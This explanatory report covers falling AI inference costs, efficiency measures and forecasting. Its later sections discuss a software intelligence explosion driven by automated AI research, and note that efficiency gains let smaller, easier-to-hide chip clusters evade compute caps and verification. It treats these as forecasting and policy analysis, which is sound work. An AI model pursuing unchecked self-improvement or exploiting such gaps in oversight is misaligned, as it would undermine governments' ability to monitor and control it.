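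Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing each parameter at lower precision, in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. A model with 70 billion parameters then takes up 70 or 35 GB instead of 140 GB. When a chip serves only a few users, it spends most of its time reading parameters from memory, so halving their size can nearly double its speed. The savings are limited because coarser rounding eventually damages the model. No parameter can take up less than one bit, so a model already stored in 4 bits could shrink at most another fourfold.

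**Speculative decoding.** A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. If it accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is:

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass through the large model produces 3.4 tokens on average. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass, text comes out 2.8 times as fast. Speedups of two to three times are common in practice. The method saves time because the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory, so it helps less when the chip is already busy with many users. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic, since the large model processes five tokens for every 3.4 it keeps.

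These savings don't simply multiply, because several of them address the same shortage of memory. Byrnes guesses that such engineering might make a hastily built system 20 times as efficient, but might make a system that engineers have already spent many months improving only about three times as efficient.

A FLOP count would miss most of these gains, so some researchers measure whole systems. Artificial Analysis replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in the year to late 2026, while the arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6×. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. This increase includes gains from better chip memory as well as from software.

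### Why the price of a token can mislead

Suppose a company cuts its price from $10 to $2 per million tokens, but its new reasoning model uses 20,000 tokens to solve a problem that took the old model 2,000. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but solving the problem now costs 4 cents instead of 2.

For this reason, Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 analysis of token prices. It also compared six of its price trends with the cost of running the whole benchmark. The results were mostly similar, but in the case with the largest mismatch, the token price fell by a factor of 400 a year while the cost of running the benchmark fell by a factor of only 200.

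Token prices can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. To get that score, o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 generated about 5 million in December 2025. GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much each, but the cost of running the whole test fell by a factor of three in eight months, or about 5× a year.

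Old capabilities get cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× a year. They cite OpenAI's o3, which in December 2024 cost about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more on each answer. Among the models that offered the best value on GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast at a constant cost.

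Toby Ord argues that this burden will last, because a company pays for inference every time someone uses a model and can't spread the cost over more users. Epoch AI replies that the burden on any particular task is temporary. If an AI system can first do a job for $50,000 and costs fall tenfold a year, the same job will cost $500 two years later. It would cost $2,000 if costs fell fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's rough range. Both positions are compatible with the data, because costs can rise for someone who always wants the best model while they fall for any fixed task.

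Zhu could not establish any decline in the cost of completed tasks across the whole market. But the data were weak, because Zhu used token counts from July or August 2026 for every earlier month and included only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier.

### Paying more for training to save on running

A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer. If people will process T tokens with the finished model, its total compute is:

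Total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

When T is small, the first term dominates, and the developer should choose the size that makes training cheapest. When T is large, a smaller model is better even if it needs much more text. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, these four models all have the same loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Running compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
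| 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1× | 1× |
| 7.5 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.2× | 1/2 |
| 3.75 billion | 12 trillion | 2.7× | 1/4 |
| 1.9 billion | 620 trillion | 70× | 1/8 |

Halving the model's parameter count once takes about 2 × 10²² extra FLOP in training and saves 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token the model processes, so it reduces total compute after about 1.2 trillion tokens. The second halving does so after another 20 trillion. OpenRouter alone handled 164 trillion tokens a week in October 2026, so a popular model could reach that number quickly. The third halving needs more training text than any developer has, and below about 1.4 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough to maintain the same capability.

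The developer also has limited time to recover the extra cost. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from rivals.

The venture capital firm a16z named longer training as a major reason for falling inference costs in 2024. If this is right, part of the decline came from developers using more compute for training. In the table, the model with 3.75 billion parameters would have four times the capability density of the one with 15 billion, although both use the same algorithm.

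Developers can also run a model for longer on each problem instead of training it more. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. The model's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that matching the improvement from inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

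Epoch AI considers that figure weak evidence, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts contain few points. Better algorithms can also change the result. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved reinforcement learning method raised scores more than twice as fast as a standard one. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model tasks it could not do before, however long it was allowed to think.

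### Whether distillation can keep lowering prices

Byrnes proposes that the 3× yearly decline in cost comes mainly from distillation, but doesn't test this. As the best large models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then reach scores that used to require a large model. If Byrnes is right, costs can keep falling while the best models keep improving, but the decline would slow soon after they stopped.

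Xiao and colleagues found that distilled models usually have a lower density than the models they came from. This is compatible with Byrnes, because they compared each student with its teacher, not with a model of the student's size trained without distillation. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters has a density of 2, and its 10-billion-parameter student has a density of 1.5. The student performs like a reference model with 15 billion parameters. If ordinary training would have given it a density of 1, distillation reduced the size needed for that score by a third.

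Distillation may also lower the cost of each level of capability by only a limited amount. Epoch AI expects that models below some size can't have strong general abilities, however well developers distil them. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of useful work.

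In that case, the price of reaching any given score would fall quickly at first and then level off. Researchers could still measure a fast average decline as long as they kept adding newer, higher scores. The results of Gundlach and colleagues fit this pattern, since costs fell 31× a year for the highest scores and only 1.7× for the lowest. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis fits it less well, because prices fell faster after January 2024 even for scores that models had first reached before then, although those data end in early 2025.

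The limit probably comes sooner for some abilities than for others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests that a model's size limits how many facts it can hold. If so, a small model can learn to reason like a large one without storing as many facts. GPT-5.6 Luna shows a similar pattern, whether or not OpenAI distilled it. It beat GPT-5.5 on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work but trailed it on academic knowledge.

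## What forecasts and compute rules do with efficiency rates

To project how capable AI systems will become, forecasters multiply the growth of training compute by the growth of efficiency, which gives the growth of effective compute. They then convert the result into a capability score or compare it with an estimate of the compute some future system would need.

### A three-year projection

Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, close to the 4.2-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from Epoch AI's data. After three years they are 4³, or 64, times as large. The rest of the projection depends on the efficiency rate:

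| After three years | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in physical compute | 64× | 64× |
| Gain from better methods | 27× | 1,000× |
| Growth in effective compute | 1,700× | 64,000× |
| Rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, at nine points per tenfold increase | 29 points | 43 points |
| Compute needed for a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |

The two projections differ by a factor of 37, equivalent to 2.6 more years of growth in physical compute. Neither rate is extreme. The lower is the usual round figure for pretraining, and the higher is Anson Ho's guess for all software progress. At 2× and 50× a year, the ends of Ho's 80% interval, effective compute would grow by factors of 512 and 8 million, respectively.

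At its recent pace of 14 points a year, the index would rise 42 points in three years, close to the faster projection. This only weakly supports 10×, because the nine-point conversion is uncertain.

The same disagreement shifts forecast dates by years. If a capability needs a million times today's effective compute, developers would reach it in 5.6 years at the slower rate and 3.7 years at the faster one. The gap grows with the amount of compute required. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model originally gave a median date of around 2050 for AI that matches human abilities. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

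Multiplying the two rates also assumes they are independent. If innovations help more at larger scales, efficiency grows more slowly when training runs stop growing. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 averaged 3.5× a year for models that grew with the frontier and 1.9× for models that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over a three-year freeze on the size of training runs, the first rate would give a 43-fold gain and the second a sevenfold gain. Even the second rate may be wrong for a freeze at today's scale, because it comes from very small models.

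### The ratio r

Some forecasters ask what would happen if AI systems did all the research. One possibility is a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with a fixed stock of hardware. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again. Whether each round comes faster than the last depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

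Many models capture this with one ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Both growth rates are logarithmic. Doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. When r is above 1, each doubling of research raises efficiency by more than enough to produce the next doubling, so progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress slows down.

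Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4× a year, or 0.86 in natural logarithms. Dividing the logarithm of a yearly efficiency gain by 0.86 gives r. In the simplest model, where the amount of research is proportional to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the previous one |
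|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 0.75 | 27% longer |
| 2.5× | 1.07 | 4% shorter |
| 3× | 1.28 | 14% shorter |
| 10× | 2.7 | 35% shorter |

The disputed rates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold. Crossing it may bring only a gradual acceleration. At an r of 1.07, efficiency would have to improve about a thousandfold before its doubling time fell to two-thirds of its starting value.

Tadepalli collects published estimates whose central values run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of their ranges include 1. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Most earlier estimates used training efficiency, but this one relies mainly on the falling cost of running models at a fixed score, because that determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. Tadepalli pools the cost figure with three training estimates to get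 a rate of 2.5× a year.

Tadepalli also argues that efficiency alone is not enough for an explosion. AI systems must also take over new kinds of research tasks quickly, or the tasks that only people can do will hold back progress. Taking over tasks quickly is not enough either, because a fixed number of chips gets spread more thinly as AI systems take on more tasks. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs describe past AI development and are very uncertain.

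Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

### Whether scale-dependent gains inflate r

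The efficiency rates used to calculate r come from a period when training runs grew enormously. Part of the measured gain may come from that growth, which would largely stop in an explosion with fixed hardware. If so, an r based on past rates would be too high.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the objection with made-up numbers. Suppose researchers discover mixture-of-experts models when the largest training runs use 10²² FLOP, and the method gives an efficiency gain of only 1.1×. Years later, training runs use 10²⁵ FLOP and the same method gives a gain of 4×. An analyst who credits researchers with the full 4× is counting a gain that required a thousand times as much compute.

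Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare each new model with one from the recent past. In his example, which is also invented, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It can calculate the gain from the new methods in two ways:

| Invented figures | New model at full scale | New methods shrunk to the old scale |
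|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |

A company would naturally use the full-scale calculation, since it has already trained the 2026 model. Davidson guesses that this calculation is the source of rumours of 10× annual gains. The calculation at the old scale is the right one for r, because it excludes the benefit of the extra compute. For this, the company has to train a smaller model with the new methods, or already know how those methods scale.

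The two answers are fairly close because compute only tripled between the models. According to the slopes Gundlach and colleagues measured, the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows 1.5-fold when compute triples and 15-fold when compute grows a thousandfold. A company that updates its baseline every year therefore avoids most of the inflation in a comparison with a ten-year-old method.

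However, even a small correction can matter near the threshold. The logarithm of the gain in Davidson's example falls by 24%. If research inputs grow at Tadepalli's rate, this would lower r from 1.40 to 1.07, just above 1. The same percentage cut would lower Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to 0.81, but that estimate rests mainly on running costs, so the correction may not fully apply to it.

Davidson's answer also depends on a guess about what companies do internally. It is less reassuring about public estimates, many of which compare models over several years or fit one rate to a decade of results. Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed for both calculations.

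Ho was less certain in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He thinks earlier analyses made two errors that push estimates of r in opposite directions. They assumed efficiency gains of 3× a year, which he considers too low. Replacing 3× with his estimate of 10× more than doubles r if research inputs stay the same. They also ignored the contribution of growing training runs to measured software progress, so they attributed too much of that progress to research effort.

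Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before looking into the question, but he doesn't rule it out. Researchers might find methods that give large gains without extra compute, though he suspects such methods are hard to find, since few have turned up so far. The size of training runs might also matter less if AI systems could improve models mainly through better data, by building better reinforcement learning tasks. Ho gives roughly a 15% chance to extremely fast progress, on the order of a 100,000-fold software gain in a year.

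Scale dependence can even make an explosion seem more likely. Forethought suggests that larger training runs may open up useful methods that nobody could have noticed at smaller scales. Past rates of discovery would then be a poor guide to what automated researchers could find with much more hardware. Those researchers might have many more methods available if the explosion began when training runs used 10³² FLOP than if it began at 10²⁷. This is speculative, but it means that a low r measured today might not stay low.

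### Wider access and a moving frontier

Governments use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Efficiency gains weaken the link between compute and capability, through the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. The following invented example shows both. Three developers never change their compute budgets, and a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The table gives each developer's effective compute, measured in today's FLOP, if efficiency improves 3× a year:

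| Developer's budget | Today | After 2.1 years | After 4.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

The second developer reaches the dangerous capability after 2.1 years and the third after 4.2 (the access effect). By then the largest developer is still ahead, with models that would have taken 10²⁸ FLOP using the original methods (the performance effect).

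Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Governments can therefore learn about a danger from a few companies and prepare for it before it spreads. The time they have depends on how fast efficiency improves. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 4.2 years behind if efficiency improves 3× a year, 2 years behind at 10×, and 1.1 years behind at the 60× in the title of MIRI's paper. If efficiency gains grow with scale, the largest developers benefit more than small ones, and the delay is longer.

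### Anthropic's statements about its training compute

Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they came out, so the disclosure gave outsiders a rare indication of how much compute leading models need. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to a comment by the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

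Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been so fast in recent years that it has dominated the growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心, he also claimed that as AI makes research more productive, a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, even without limiting the pace of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

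An upper limit on the size of the training runs behind Anthropic's best models doesn't show how fast those runs grew. If they barely grew, the company's recent gains can't have come mostly from using old methods at larger scales. That would weaken the argument that fixed training compute would stop an explosion.

The word "most" also allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. A developer would then need 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match the later Fable 5.2.

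### The 10²⁶ threshold in state law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic, which endorsed the law. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to 机器之心.

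Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore fall below the threshold in both states. A company that has trained even one model above it is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires a report at release only for models above the threshold, so a company could release a leading model that falls below it without a report.

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is older than either law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in American bills to President Biden's executive order on AI, which used 10²⁶ in October 2023. If efficiency has improved 3× a year since then, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 matches one that would have needed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2023 methods. To keep covering the same capabilities, the threshold would have had to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or to 8 × 10²² if efficiency improved 10× a year.

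Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argues that a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models if used alone, and says an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has already fallen outside the rules because of it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures, so this is a guess.

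In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that federal rules cover developers of models that need more than 10²⁵ FLOP, provided the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The European Union already presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

A tenfold cut would offset only 2.1 years of efficiency gains at 3× a year, or one year at 10×. To account for this, the proposal would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting in 2027, but California's legislature would have to change the compute threshold.

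The financial test spares small companies and universities the cost of compliance, but it also exempts the developers that would eventually gain capabilities through the access effect. A company with $50 million in revenue could train a model that was dangerous by the standards of two years earlier and remain exempt, however low the compute threshold. Rules for the largest developers can reveal new dangers early, but governments need other measures once a capability becomes cheap to develop.

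### Caps on training and research

Some proposals would forbid large training runs instead of attaching duties to them. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters assume the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. At that rate, developers under the cap would match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP models in 4.2 years. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which its drafters concede is controversial.

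If the gains depend mostly on scale, a cap on training would work better than the 3× figure implies. At 1.9× a year, the rate from the fixed-size reconstruction, catching up would take about seven years. Forethought concludes that there would be less need to ban or monitor research. Plans that let training runs grow while holding back algorithms would work less well, because larger runs make the advantage of a scale-dependent method easier to see, and researchers would probably find it anyway.

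Any such cap depends on inspectors finding the computers that could be used to break it. At 40% of its maximum speed, an H100 chip would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so finishing in 100 days takes roughly 29,000 chips. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, 290 chips could produce the same model in the same time, and a cluster of that size is much easier to hide. This is why backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures are bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them.

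A limit on compute could also slow the discovery of new methods, but Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or under a limit of eight H100 chips.

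That count gives a minor change to a network layer the same weight as a major new design, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the gain. It also leaves out failed ideas, on which researchers use a lot of compute. Among the innovations that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled every year, which suggests that a fixed cap would block more of them over time. A method discovered on eight chips may also give most of its benefit in training runs that the cap forbids.

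The compute a company uses for all its experiments may be a better target than the size of any one run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone raises it by 46%, and a company with fixed research compute would need 3.5 times as much labour to double its pace.

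If AI tools make researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli estimates that counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. Tadepalli argues that this result favours rules that restrict research compute. Such rules could limit a company even if all its training runs stay below 10²⁶ FLOP.
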